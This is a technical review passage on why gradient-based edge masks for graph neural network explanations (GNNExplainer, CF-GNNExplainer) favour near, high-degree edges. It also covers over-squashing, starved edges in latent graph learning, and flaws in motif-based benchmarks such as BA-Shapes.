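The network in the derivation has no nonlinear functions and no degree normalisation. In each layer, a node adds its neighbours' vectors to its own. The output is $(A+I)^2XW$, where $A$ has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes, the identity matrix $I$ keeps each node's own vector, $X$ contains the node features, and $W$ turns the final vectors into class scores. Each node's feature vector nearly reveals its label, because it has a 1 in the position of the node's class and 0 elsewhere, plus random noise with mean $\mu$.

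With a mask weight $M_{ij}$ on each undirected edge, the target $i$ has this vector after two layers:

$$r_i=x_i+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}M_{ij}x_j+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}M_{ij}\Big(x_j+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(j)}M_{ju}x_u\Big).$$

A neighbour's vector $x_j$ reaches the target twice, because it can cross the edge in either layer and stay in place in the other. The innermost sum adds the vectors of the nodes $u$ two hops away. It also includes the target's own vector, which crosses the edge to $j$ and back, so it is multiplied by $M_{ij}^2$.

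Now take only the entry of $r_i$ for the target's own class, $s_i$, and treat it as the class score. Let $\delta_u$ be 1 if node $u$ is in the target's class and 0 otherwise, and let $\varepsilon_u$ be the noise in that entry. For an edge that touches the target, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial M_{ij}}=2(\delta_j+\varepsilon_j)+2M_{ij}(1+\varepsilon_i)+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(j)\setminus i}M_{ju}(\delta_u+\varepsilon_u),$$

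and for an edge between $j$ and a node $u$ two hops away it is

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial M_{ju}}=M_{ij}(\delta_u+\varepsilon_u).$$

These formulas assume that $u$ is not also a neighbour of the target.

Loveland and Caceres subtract the far edge's derivative from the near edge's for each combination of classes. The table shows this difference without the noise or the sum over $j$'s other neighbours. The last two columns give its value when all mask weights are 0.5, about where GNNExplainer starts, and when they are 1.

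| Class of neighbour $j$ | Class of far node $u$ | Near minus far | Weights 0.5 | Weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as target | same as target | $M_{ij}+2$ | 2.5 | 3 |
| different | same as target | $M_{ij}$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| same as target | different | $2M_{ij}+2$ | 3 | 4 |
| different | different | $2M_{ij}$ | 1 | 2 |

### Distance

All the differences in the table are positive, so the near edge gets the larger gradient whatever the classes. This is because every message from $u$ must also cross the near edge, which joins $j$ to the target. The near edge's gradient therefore includes the contributions of both the far edge's message and the messages that start at $j$.

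Loveland and Caceres state this result for mask weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes it weaker. Because $M_{ij}$ is then negative half the time, the difference averages 2 if $j$ is in the target's class but 0 if it is not. With positive weights, the preference for near edges holds in all four cases.

Loveland and Caceres also looked for the distance effect in trained networks, using binary trees with six-node cycles or three-by-three grids attached. In a GCN, edges nearer the target had higher mask scores. The pattern was weaker in GCNII, a GCN variant designed to stop the vectors of different nodes from becoming alike. For a target inside a cycle, distance is somewhat informative, although Loveland and Caceres treat it as irrelevant to the task, which was to remove edges outside the attached shapes. Two of the target's edges always belong to the cycle, and if a single edge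 attaches the cycle to the tree, only one of the six cycle nodes has an edge that leads out. Some preference for near edges would therefore be correct, so the correlation between distance and mask score does not alone show how large the bias was.

### Degree and homophily

The effects of degree and homophily both come from the sum over $j$'s other neighbours. Let $d_j$ be the degree of $j$, $q_j$ the share of its other neighbours that are in the target's class, and $\bar m$ the average mask weight on its other edges. Averaged over the noise, the near edge's gradient is

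$$2\delta_j+2M_{ij}+2(1+M_{ij})\mu+\bar m\,(d_j-1)(q_j+\mu).$$

If the noise averages zero, degree and labels matter only through the product $(d_j-1)q_j$, which is the number of $j$'s other neighbours in the target's class. A hub whose neighbours all belong to other classes gets no advantage from its degree. If $\mu$ is positive, every extra neighbour adds to the gradient whatever its label.

Loveland and Caceres write the sum in terms of $h_j$, the homophily of $j$, and conclude that high degree and high homophily both raise the gradient. They note that an existing method for finding routes through networks deliberately uses the product $h_jd_j$. However, homophily compares $j$'s neighbours with $j$, whereas the gradient compares them with the target. The two comparisons agree only if $j$ is in the target's class. When there are two classes and $j$ is in the other one, high homophily lowers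 the gradient. For example, suppose all weights are 1, the noise is zero, and $j$ has degree 10. With a homophily of 0.8, only two of $j$'s neighbours, including the target, are in the target's class, and the gradient is 3. With a homophily of 0.2, eight are, and the gradient is 9.

The assumed range of mask weights, −1 to 1, is also a problem because such weights average zero, so $\bar m$ is zero in expectation and the advantage of degree disappears. If seven of $j$'s other neighbours are in the target's class, the sum averages 0 and typically lies within about 1.5 of 0. The sum would be 3.5 if every weight were one half, and 7 if every weight were 1.

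Common software does use positive weights, so the effect of degree has better support in practice than in the derivation. GNNExplainer's weights start near 0.5. Loveland and Caceres compare their editing method with *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2022), which searches for the fewest edge deletions that change a prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* starts every edge at an unrestricted value of 1, which the sigmoid turns into a weight of 0.73. The range from −1 to 1 appears only in that paper's random baseline, where a sigmoid also makes the weights positive.

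### From editing to explanation

Loveland and Caceres analysed masks that help to edit a network, and they say that the structural factors can coincide with true importance in some tasks and mislead in others.

With two classes, GNNExplainer's prediction term multiplies all of these derivatives by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. An edge with eight times the gradient of another on the raw score also has eight times the gradient on the prediction loss.

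The optimiser determines how much that ratio affects the mask. As explained in the previous section, Adam updates edges at similar speeds whether their gradients are large or small, and the sign of the gradient sets the direction. If the noise is zero and all weights are positive, no gradient in this derivation is negative, so the structural effects influence GNNExplainer's mask mainly through the size penalty, which lowers the weights of edges with small gradients.

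Lucic and colleagues got their best results with stochastic gradient descent. On two of their three datasets they ran it without momentum, so each step was proportional to the current gradient. Their program deletes an edge when its unrestricted number falls below 0. Without momentum, and ignoring the penalty and any change in the gradients during training, an edge with a gradient of 8 reaches that point eight times as fast as an edge with a gradient of 1. The ratio of the gradients therefore affects which edges the program deletes first. This is reasonable for their purpose, because deleting the edges with the largest effects is a good way to change a prediction with few deletions.

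### A worked example

A smaller network makes it easier to compare gradients with the effect of removal. It has two linear layers and no self-loops. The features are labels without noise, and each arc has its own mask weight, set to 1. The target $i$ has degree 4. One of its neighbours, $j$, is a hub of degree 10 with eight neighbours in the target's class. Another, $k$, has degree 2, and both its neighbours are in that class. Both counts include $i$ itself.

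Writing $\omega_{ab}$ for the weight of the arc from $a$ to $b$, the score of the target's class is

$$s_i=\sum_{a\in\mathcal N(i)}c_i\,\omega_{ai}\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(a)}c_a\,\omega_{ua}\,\delta_u.$$

Every $c$ is 1 with sum aggregation, while $c_a=1/d_a$ with mean aggregation. The denominators here stay fixed when a weight changes. The gradient of the arc from $j$ to the target is then $8$ for the sum and $\frac14\cdot\frac{8}{10}=0.2$ for the mean.

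| Arc | Gradient, sum | Gradient, mean |
|---|---|---|
| from hub $j$ to the target | 8 | 0.2 |
| from $k$ to the target | 2 | 0.25 |
| from a same-class node to $j$ | 1 | 0.025 |
| from a same-class node to $k$ | 1 | 0.125 |

With a sum, the hub's arc gets four times the gradient of $k$'s arc, but with a mean, $k$'s arc gets the larger gradient, because only the share of same-class neighbours matters, and that is 80% for $j$ and 100% for $k$. A GCN without self-loops gives the same values as the mean if all the neighbours of $j$ and $k$ have degree 4. It divides by the square root of $j$'s degree when $j$ receives a message and again when $j$ sends one, so in total it divides by the degree. The hubs' advantage in Loveland and Caceres's derivation therefore depends on leaving out degree normalisation, which the GCNs in their experiments normally include.

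The choice does not affect the preference for near arcs along the same route. In both columns, the arc from $j$ to the target has eight times the gradient of a same-class arc into $j$, because it carries eight such messages and normalisation shrinks them all equally. A far arc can score higher than a near arc on a different route. If only one of the hub's ten neighbours were in the target's class, the hub's arc to the target would have a gradient of 0.025 under the mean, less than the 0.125 of a far arc into $k$.

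### Why these gradients are correct about the model

The formula for $s_i$ never multiplies an arc weight by itself, so the score is linear in each weight, and changing one weight from 1 to 0 lowers the score by exactly the gradient with respect to that weight. Setting the weight of the hub's arc to 0 lowers the score by 8 with a sum and by 0.2 with a mean. Doing the same to one same-class arc into the hub lowers it by 1 with a sum and by 0.025 with a mean.

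He and colleagues prove a more general version for linear GNNs that sum their messages, at any depth, when each edge has a separate weight in every layer. Within a layer, the gradient of an edge equals the effect of silencing it there, and the gradients of all the layer's edges add up to the whole score. This also explains much of the preference for near edges. Far from the target there are usually more edges, and they have to share the same total. (Over many hops, other causes of decay come in as well.)

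Adding up scores from different layers counts some contributions twice. With sum aggregation, removing both the hub's arc and a same-class arc into the hub lowers the score by 8, although their gradients add up to 9, because no arc into the hub has any effect once the hub's arc is gone. This is why ORE, Loveland and Caceres's editing method, recomputes the mask after each round of deletions.

If an arc's importance means how much silencing it changes the output, the eightfold preference is correct, because this network relies on the hub's arc eight times as much as on any one of the arcs behind it. The same scores could be wrong by the ground-truth standard, for instance if the designated explanation is a planted shape that includes the far arcs but not the hub's arc. They would also be wrong for someone looking for false links spread evenly over the graph. In both cases, the gradient would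 still describe the network correctly.

The match holds when arcs are silenced and the denominators stay fixed, as in PyTorch Geometric. Lucic and colleagues instead recompute the degrees from the masked graph, which can change the sign of an arc's score here too. Suppose each of the target's two remaining neighbours has 90% of its own neighbours in the target's class. The target's score is then 0.9, the average of 0.8 from the hub, 1 from $k$, and 0.9 from each of the other two. If the arcs' weights also enter the target's denominator, the gradient is −0.025 for the hub's arc and +0.025 for $k$'s arc. Deleting the hub's arc raises the score to 0.933, and deleting $k$'s arc lowers it to 0.867.

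Di Mauro and colleagues prove that in the first layer of a network with weighted sums, the difference between deleting an arc and silencing it comes entirely from the remaining messages. The same is true for the target here. Deleting the hub's arc removes a message of 0.2, but it also raises the weight of each of the three remaining messages from a quarter to a third, which adds 0.233.

### Where the gradient and the effect part

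For any network that responds smoothly to an arc's weight, the effect of silencing the arc is the average of its gradient as the weight goes from 0 to 1:

$$\Phi(\omega=1)-\Phi(\omega=0)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\omega}\,d\omega.$$

The gradient on the unmasked graph is only the value at the end of this range. It equals the effect when the gradient is constant over the range, as in the worked example. Otherwise the two can differ, even in sign.

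An edge's gradient and the drop in score from removing it differ even in the derivation of Loveland and Caceres, where the network is linear, because the target's own vector crosses an undirected edge twice. Suppose $j$ and $k$ are in the target's class and keep the neighbours they had in the worked example. In the original network with self-loops, the gradients of their edges at weight 1 are 11 and 5, while removing the edges lowers the score by 10 and 4. The gradient exceeds the drop by 1 for both edges, so the two measures rank them in the same order here.

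#### Nonlinear activations

A ReLU can make an arc's gradient larger or smaller than the effect of silencing the arc. If a message of 8 enters a unit that subtracts 6 before applying the ReLU, the output is 2. The arc's gradient is 8, but silencing the arc lowers the output by only 2.

The opposite error occurs when a unit is inactive. Suppose it receives the messages 3 and −4. The sum is −1, the ReLU returns 0, and both arcs have a gradient of 0. Removing the arc with −4 would raise the output to 3. GNNExplainer is unlikely to find this, because halving both messages still gives a sum of −0.5. PyTorch Geometric sets an edge's score to 0 if its first gradient is exactly 0, so both arcs get a score of 0 unless the random start activates the unit. Real networks have many units per node, so exact zeros are rarer, but the gradient still misses part of an edge's effect wherever a unit is inactive.

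He and colleagues deal with ReLUs by assuming that each unit is active independently with the same probability $\rho$. Averaged over these random activations, an $L$-layer network behaves like the linear network with the same weights, scaled by $\rho^L$. In a single prediction, however, the messages determine which units are active, and removing an edge can switch some of them on or off.

Their experiments suggest that the linear result is still a useful approximation. In one experiment, a four-layer GNN predicted how many steps separate each node from the nearest of 50 infected nodes in a random graph of 1,000. Gradients and occlusion computed separately for each layer gave very similar scores in all four layers. The approximation does not extend to masks with one weight per edge for the whole network. In their sign test of these masks, almost all gradients in graph classification changed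 sign somewhere between 0 and 1.

#### Saturated outputs

The earlier example of an edge that contributes 8 to the input of a sigmoid was a case of saturation, because the output had stopped responding to further evidence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the problem to the function's shape around the current input, so any method that uses only that local shape is vulnerable to it. The gradient can be exactly zero. In an older example that *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is zero at 2 because the output is flat there.

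The effect of saturation on an edge mask depends on where it occurs. Suppose the predicted probability is the sigmoid of the score in the worked example, with sum aggregation, and the other two neighbours contribute nothing. The score is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The sigmoid multiplies all the gradients by the same tiny factor, so the hub's arc still has four times the gradient of $k$'s arc. Silencing the hub's arc lowers the probability by 0.119, while silencing $k$'s arc lowers it by 0.0003, about 400 times less. The gradient is therefore a poor estimate of the size of these effects, but it ranks the arcs correctly because, with two classes, the probability always rises with the score. Saturation inside the network may not preserve this order, because it can shrink the gradient along one route to the target and leave another unaffected.

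The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If only one arc's weight varies and the others stay at full weight, this average equals the effect of silencing that arc. If the method scales all arcs up together, their scores add up to the total change in output, but an individual score may not equal the effect of silencing its arc. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), an early account of saturation in neural networks, also presents integration as a way to address the problem, but describes it as slower and still capable of giving highly misleading results.

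#### Redundant edges

When edges are redundant, the gradient can match the effect of silencing one arc but not the effect of silencing several together. Suppose each neighbour of the target counts its own same-class neighbours up to a maximum of 5, which a ReLU can implement. The hub has eight, so every arc into it has a gradient of 0, and silencing any one of them changes nothing, but silencing four lowers the count to 4. Node $k$ has only two, so each arc into it has a gradient of 1. The arcs into the hub therefore score below those into $k$ because the hub has so many same-class neighbours.

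Adding up the effects of single edges can also overestimate their combined effect. Lucic and colleagues deleted all the edges around a target, the ones with the largest gradients in Loveland and Caceres's derivation. In two of their datasets, trees with attached cycles or grids, this did not change the prediction for any node inside a cycle or grid, evidently because their trained GCNs assign an isolated node to the same class. Yet CF-GNNExplainer changed 79% of predictions on the tree-and-cycle dataset by deleting about two edges on average, and 93% on the tree-and-grid dataset by deleting about one and a half.

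#### Masks trained jointly

GNNExplainer changes all the weights at once, so an arc's gradient depends on the current weights of the arcs before and after it on the same route. Training can therefore remove an arc that has a large gradient on the unmasked graph. Suppose that, in the mean version of the worked example, a constant added to the score brings the predicted probability to 0.9. With the usual size penalty, an arc then needs a gradient above 0.05 to keep its weight. The arc out of the hub has a gradient of 0.2 at first, but the arcs into the hub have gradients of only 0.025, so training lowers their weights. As those weights approach 0, the hub sends less, the gradient of its outgoing arc falls below 0.05, and a long enough run removes that arc too. The route through $k$ remains because its arcs have gradients of 0.25 and 0.125.

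Here the mask no longer reflects what each arc contributes. The route through the hub adds 0.2 to the score and the route through $k$ adds only slightly more, 0.25. But the hub's route needs nine arcs and $k$'s needs three, and the penalty applies to each arc. Under degree normalisation, joint training can therefore turn a slight preference for the low-degree neighbour into keeping its route and discarding the hub's. This is an error when judged by effect on the output, unlike the preferences in the table of gradients.

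Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured how much a jointly trained mask can miss in their star-shaped graphs of coloured edges. They defined the correct edges as all those of the two colours that the network compares. Every edge that GNNExplainer selected was correct, but it found only 16.8% of the correct edges. Integrated gradients found 93.5% of them, and 88.3% of its selections were correct. Both methods explained the same network, so the edges GNNExplainer missed reflect how it trains its mask rather than what the network used.

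They found a related problem with distance in a three-layer network that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and things across documents. Messages in the bottom layer pass through the most layers before they affect the answer. GNNExplainer gave this layer 4.3% of its total score and integrated gradients gave it 11.3%, but dropping it lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. Some of this damage may come from the drastic change of removing a whole layer, which gives the network inputs unlike those in its training. But that also applies to the top layer, so the low scores probably understate how much this model relies on the bottom layer.

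## Theory: when a weak gradient from distant edges reflects the model itself

A distant edge can get a low score because of how mask training works, but also because the GNN hardly responds to it. In most GNNs a node's influence on the target fades quickly with distance, so an accurate measure of an edge's effect has to fade too. A low score that reflects this fading is correct about the model, but it can still mislead a user who wants to learn about the world the graph represents.

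### How fast influence fades

One way to measure a node's influence is the rate at which the target's final vector changes with that node's features. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proved an upper limit on this sensitivity. Suppose the node $s$ is $r+1$ hops from the target $i$, the network has $r+1$ layers, and every feature and vector is a single number. Then

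$$\left|\frac{\partial h_i^{(r+1)}}{\partial x_s}\right|\le (c_\phi c_\psi)^{r+1}\,\big(\hat A^{\,r+1}\big)_{is}.$$

The normalised adjacency matrix $\hat A$ contains the GCN coefficient $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$ for every pair of linked nodes and every self-loop. Each entry of $\hat A^{\,r+1}$ is a sum over all walks of $r+1$ steps between two nodes, where each walk contributes the product of its coefficients. The constants $c_\phi$ and $c_\psi$ bound the gradients of the update function $\phi$ and the message function $\psi$.

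For a binary tree with the target at its root, Topping and colleagues give the matrix entry as $\tfrac12\cdot 3^{-r}$. The root has two neighbours and every node between it and $s$ has three, so the first hop divides the influence by two and each later hop divides it by three. At five hops this leaves 1/162, or about 0.006. (This value is for a random walk without self-loops. With the self-loops in $\hat A$, each later hop divides the influence by four, so it fades faster.) But the tree has 32 nodes at that distance, and their entries add up to 0.20, so together they can have considerable influence if their messages agree, even though each node has very little.

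The limit carries over to edges by the chain rule. If $a_w^{(\ell)}$ is the sum of the messages arriving at node $w$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_u^{(\ell)}$ is the message from $u$ before its coefficient $c_{uw}$, then

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\omega_{uw}^{(\ell)}}=\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a_w^{(\ell)}}\;c_{uw}\,m_u^{(\ell)}.$$

An arc's gradient is therefore the strength of its message multiplied by the target's sensitivity to the node $w$ that receives it. If the target barely responds to $w$, all arcs into $w$ get small gradients, however informative their messages are. The preference for near edges in Loveland and Caceres's two-layer derivation is a short-distance case of this effect.

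An upper limit doesn't prove that the influence is small. In the tree, a slope product $c_\phi c_\psi$ of 3 would cancel the decay, and training can produce large weights. However, large weights also amplify messages from nearby nodes, so they may do little to change the share of influence that comes from distant ones.

### Influence as a random walk

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) worked out these shares in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*. They measure one node's influence on another by summing the absolute derivatives of the second node's final vector with respect to the first node's features, then dividing by the total over all nodes. Their theorem covers a $k$-layer GCN that averages over each node and its neighbours. In expectation, each node's influence on the target equals the probability that a $k$-step random walk from the target ends at that node.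 At each step, the walk is equally likely to choose the current node or any one of its neighbours.

In the proof, the derivative is a sum over all walks of $k$ steps. Each walk contributes the product of $1/\tilde d$ along its route, multiplied by the layers' learned weights and by 1 if the ReLUs on the way are all active or 0 if not. Xu and colleagues assume that every walk is active with the same probability, as He and colleagues did for edge gradients. This probability and the learned weights are then the same for all walks, so they cancel in the shares and only the degrees remain. Kipf and Welling's normalisation gives nearly the same result, with small differences where the two end nodes have different degrees.

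Influence can be concentrated near the target. On a long line of nodes, for example, the walk moves left, moves right or stays, each with probability 1/3. In a six-layer network, the target's own features then have 19% of the influence, and each node six hops away has 0.14%. The target and the nodes within two hops of it together have 79%. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) summarises such a distribution by its average distance. Here that average is about 1.6 hops, although the network can reach six.

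Adding layers extends the range only slowly because the walk keeps turning back. *Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) shows that for methods that repeatedly average over neighbours, doubling the range takes roughly four times as many updates.

To check the theorem, Xu and colleagues drew heat maps of influence in GCNs with two, four and six layers trained on Cora. The maps look much like those of the random walks, but this is a comparison by eye, and a single prediction can differ from an average over activations. Networks with residual connections, which carry a node's old vector forward, resembled random walks that stay at the same node more often.

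Influence also doesn't always fade with distance. In the densely connected core of a social network, a random walk spreads almost evenly over all the nodes within a few steps, so every node there has nearly the same influence on the target. A walk that starts in the tree-like outskirts of the same network stays near its starting node for much longer. In the same GNN, influence can therefore decline steeply with distance for one target and barely decline for another. A fixed correction for distance, such as multiplying every score by the same factor per hop, would be wrong for at least one of them.

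### Over-squashing, at long and short range

Over-squashing is the loss of information when a GNN compresses messages from a rapidly growing number of nodes into fixed-size vectors. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, tested for it with a binary tree. Each leaf has an identifier and a label, and the network must return the label of the leaf whose identifier matches the target node's. They measured training accuracy, so a failure means the network could not fit even the examples it had seen. GCNs and GINs began to fail at a depth of four, with only 16 leaves.

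Later work often uses "over-squashing" for weak sensitivity to distant nodes. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*, a 2026 survey by Attali, Pernelle and colleagues, combines this meaning with compression. It defines over-squashing as a rapid decay of influence with distance that leaves many signals compressed. But Mishayev, Amir and colleagues found in *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) that compression and weak gradients can occur separately.

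Their main example has $n$ source nodes, $n$ target nodes and one central node that links them all. Each target must copy the label of the source with the same identifier. Two layers are enough in principle, but the central node has to hold all the labels at once. As $n$ grew from 10 to 200, the accuracy of GCNs fell while their gradients shrank only slightly. When a label had to travel to the opposite side of a ring, gradients and accuracy both fell as the ring grew, although a vector of constant size can carry the label any distance.

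Mishayev and colleagues also proved that, with $n$ sources and $b$ bits per number, the central node's vectors need at least $\frac{n}{2b}\log_2\frac n2$ numbers in total. For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, the minimum is only 21. Their networks had 256 or 1,024 per layer, so lack of space doesn't explain the failures. The researchers suspect that the harder problem is packing a large set of features into one vector without distorting the set.

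For edge masks, this means a gradient of normal size doesn't guarantee that an edge's message arrives in a usable form. In the two-hop task, all the source edges are equally far from a target, and a network that has mixed up their labels may respond to many of them. A mask that spreads its weight over the wrong sources would then describe the network accurately, and distance would not explain the error.

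### Bias or faithful report

One of Bianchi's test tasks illustrates the disagreement. A path contains a marked source with one of five labels, a marked query some distance away, and three marked distractors with unrelated labels. The network must copy the source's label to the query. Suppose a trained network has not learned to use a distant source and guesses from nodes near the query instead. Silencing the edges around the source then barely changes the output, so low weights for those edges are correct if the weights are meant to measure effect on the output. But the source determines the correct label, so the mask will mislead anyone who uses it to find where that label comes from. A better explainer would not help, because the model has not learned to use the source.

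Bianchi distinguishes the distances at which inputs affect a trained model from the distances that the task requires, and calls the difference the alignment gap. At best, an edge mask describes the former. Good accuracy does not show that the gap is small, since Bianchi found that a low average error can hide failures on distant interactions when these make up only a small part of the loss.

Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, doubt that real tasks usually need distant nodes. They argue that in most applications the relevant information lies within a few hops, and that GNNs can process different parts of a neighbourhood separately without losing much. They also assume that bottlenecks tend to fall between communities with different labels, where little useful information would cross, though they note that nobody has investigated this.

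Part of their evidence comes from networks that can still be trained when they are very deep. On Cora, GCNII's accuracy was 76.3% with both two and 64 layers, so a much longer reach did not improve it. On Roman-Empire, a graph on which a plain GCN does poorly, GCNII's accuracy rose from 56.9% with two layers to 65.1% with four, then declined. The useful range there seems to be longer than two hops, but still short.

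Kormann and colleagues also tried three rewiring methods, which change a graph's edges so that messages can travel more easily, on seven node-classification and four graph-classification datasets. None improved accuracy consistently, but this is weaker evidence because rewiring has side effects. Giraldo, Skianis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off between Over-smoothing and Over-squashing*, proved for simple linear GNNs that relieving bottlenecks makes the nodes' vectors become similar sooner, which could cancel out a gain from distant information. There were also exceptions, such as PROTEINS, where one method raised the best accuracy from 66.5% to 72.9%.

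Another test found no consistent link between accuracy and edge curvature, Topping and colleagues' measure of bottlenecks. But this measure does not detect the bottleneck in Mishayev and colleagues' two-hop task, so the test could have missed similar bottlenecks.

Averages can also hide differences between nodes. Xu and colleagues show cases in real data where two-layer GCNs misclassify a node that GCNs with three or four layers classify correctly, typically in tree-like surroundings. They also show cases where the deeper networks fail. When only the deeper networks classify a node correctly, a mask from the two-layer network may be faithful to that network and still leave out edges needed for the correct classification.

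Calling a benchmark long-range does not show that its tasks depend on distant edges. Bamberger and colleagues point out that the creators of the widely used Long Range Graph Benchmark relied on graph size and intuition about the subject to identify long-range tasks. Long-range tasks require large graphs, but a task on a large graph can still be local.

On present evidence, low scores for distant edges in a citation network probably mean both that the model makes little use of those edges and that the task doesn't need them. For other data, it is unclear whether the task needs distant edges, and a gradient can't settle the question. Kormann and colleagues make this criticism of gradient-based measures of range, which mix the effects of the model with those of the graph. Training a second model with a longer reach is more informative. If it predicts better, the first model was probably missing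 useful information, and the low scores in its mask should not count as evidence that distant edges are irrelevant to the task.

The argument that the scores are faithful applies only to the fading that the network itself produces, and mask training can add more. Suppose a four-layer linear network averages without self-loops on the binary tree, and each of the 16 nodes four hops away sends a message of 1. Each outermost arc then has a gradient of $\tfrac12\cdot3^{-3}\approx0.019$. With the usual size penalty and a predicted probability of 0.9, an arc needs a gradient above 0.05 to keep its weight, so training drives all 16 weights towards 0, even though these arcs together add 0.30 to the raw score. A user who concludes from the finished mask that nothing four hops away matters will be wrong about the model as well.

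### Distance from the nearest labelled node

A different distance matters when someone trains edge weights on the loss over labelled nodes. This is common in latent graph learning, where a program learns the edges and the GNN together because no reliable graph is available. *SLAPS* (Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi, 2021) showed that many of the learned weights receive no information from the labels, which is a reason not to read them as importance scores, even though they resemble an edge mask.

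Consider a two-layer GCN and an edge between two unlabelled nodes, neither of which has a labelled neighbour. No message that crosses it can reach a labelled node in two layers, so the edge does not affect the loss. Fatemi and colleagues call it a starved edge. For a graph drawn at random from all those with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, with $q$ labelled nodes chosen at random, they prove that an edge is starved with probability

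$$\Big(1-\frac qn\Big)\Big(1-\frac q{n-1}\Big)\prod_{i=1}^{2q}\left(1-\frac{m-1}{\binom n2-i}\right).$$

The first two factors give the probability that both end nodes are unlabelled. The product gives the probability that neither has an edge to any of the $q$ labelled nodes, which requires all $2q$ possible edges to be absent. For a graph of Cora's size with 140 labelled nodes, these probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.66, which multiply to give 59.4%. Fatemi and colleagues also counted the starved edges in the real graphs.

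| Dataset | Share of nodes with labels | Starved edges, random graph of the same size | Starved edges, real graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| Citeseer | 3.6% | 75.7% | 65.2% |
| Pubmed | 0.3% | 96.7% | 91.6% |

The random graph overstates the problem somewhat, but about half of Cora's edges and nearly all of Pubmed's are starved.

The theorem covers only the effect of messages, but *SLAPS* computes degrees from the learned weights, so an edge's weight also changes the degrees of its end nodes. If one of those nodes is exactly two hops from a labelled node, the edge can still affect the loss slightly. The resulting gradient reflects how much the edge dilutes other messages, not the message it carries.

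A starved edge gets zero gradient from the classification loss, and gradient descent changes a weight only in response to its gradient. If each edge has its own weight and no other loss term acts on it, a starved edge finishes training with the weight it started with, whether it is essential for classifying an unlabelled node or useless to every node. If all weights start at 1, starved edges end up among the highest scores, and if the weights start at random, their ranking is random. A size penalty would lower their weights, again regardless of importance. When a shared network computes the weights from node features, as in some versions of *SLAPS*, the weights of starved edges do change, but only as a by-product of what the network learns from other edges.

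Deeper networks leave fewer edges starved. In *Latent Graph Inference with Limited Supervision*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) extended the definition to any number of layers and found that deeper networks have fewer starved nodes, those with no labelled node within the network's range. Hundreds still remained in Citeseer with 120 labels and four layers. Too much depth can also reduce accuracy. When Fatemi and colleagues trained on the labels alone, accuracy on Cora was 66.2% with two layers, 67.1% with four and 55.8% with six.

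The proposed remedy is a second training task, in which another GNN uses the same edges to reconstruct node features after some of them have been hidden or altered. This task supplies gradients to edges far from any label and improves the predictions. But it also changes what the weights mean, because an edge can get a high weight for helping to reconstruct features, whether or not it helps predict a class.

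A mask trained for one target node, as in GNNExplainer, avoids starvation because its loss uses the network's own prediction instead of a label, and every node has a prediction. The loss is computed at the target, so every edge that can carry a message to it within the network's range can receive a gradient. Edges outside that range get no gradient, but a score of zero is appropriate for them because they carry no message to the target. A single mask over a whole graph also avoids starvation if it is trained on the network's predictions for all nodes instead of the labels of a few, because the predictions at both ends of every edge then count in the loss.

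## Experiments in which the important edges are known in advance

In most real graphs, nobody knows which edges a correct explanation should contain. Researchers therefore test explainers on artificial graphs in which they have planted the important edges. Such a test can reveal a structural bias only if irrelevant edges occur in the same positions as the planted ones. In the most popular tests, the irrelevant edges are mostly in other positions. The planted edges lie close to the target, often at nodes of low degree, so an explainer that merely ranks such edges highly gets a good score.

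### Motifs attached to a base graph

Ying and colleagues introduced the usual design together with GNNExplainer. The edges of a planted pattern, or motif, count as the right explanation. BA-Shapes attaches copies of its motif, the five-node house described earlier, to a base graph that follows the Barabási–Albert model. In this model, new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many edges, so some nodes become hubs. About 70 random edges serve as noise. BA-Community joins two of these graphs and adds node features. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach six-node cycles and three-by-three grids, respectively, to a binary tree.

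An explainer does well if it gives the motif's edges higher weights than other edges. By this measure, GNNExplainer beat a gradient baseline and an attention baseline by 17.1% on average, and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset. The attention baseline was only a loose comparison, because its weights came from a separately trained GAT rather than the model being explained. The PGExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer papers later also used BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles.

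AUC-ROC, the common score for these tests, can make a mask look better than it is. Suppose the computation graph has 500 edges, and ten irrelevant ones rank above all six house edges. The AUC-ROC is still 0.98, because each house edge outranks 484 of the 494 edges outside the house. But a user who wants all six house edges has to take the top sixteen edges, ten of which are wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is stricter, because it depends on the share of selected edges that are right. For the middle nodes of the houses, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports an average AUC-ROC of 0.98 for GNNExplainer but a PR-AUC of 0.51.

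The same study trimmed each mask to the number of edges in the planted answer and ran the GCN on the remaining edges. The predicted class changed for 66% of the top nodes and for 19% of nodes across BA-Shapes. A mask can therefore rank most house edges highly and still fail to reproduce the prediction it is meant to explain.

### Planted edges that the model does not need

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected to these benchmarks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, they warned that the model may not use the planted edges, that part of a motif may be enough for the prediction, and that a trivial rule may find the motif without explaining anything. A GNN that classifies poorly is also a problem, because an explainer can't find good reasons for predictions that aren't based on any.

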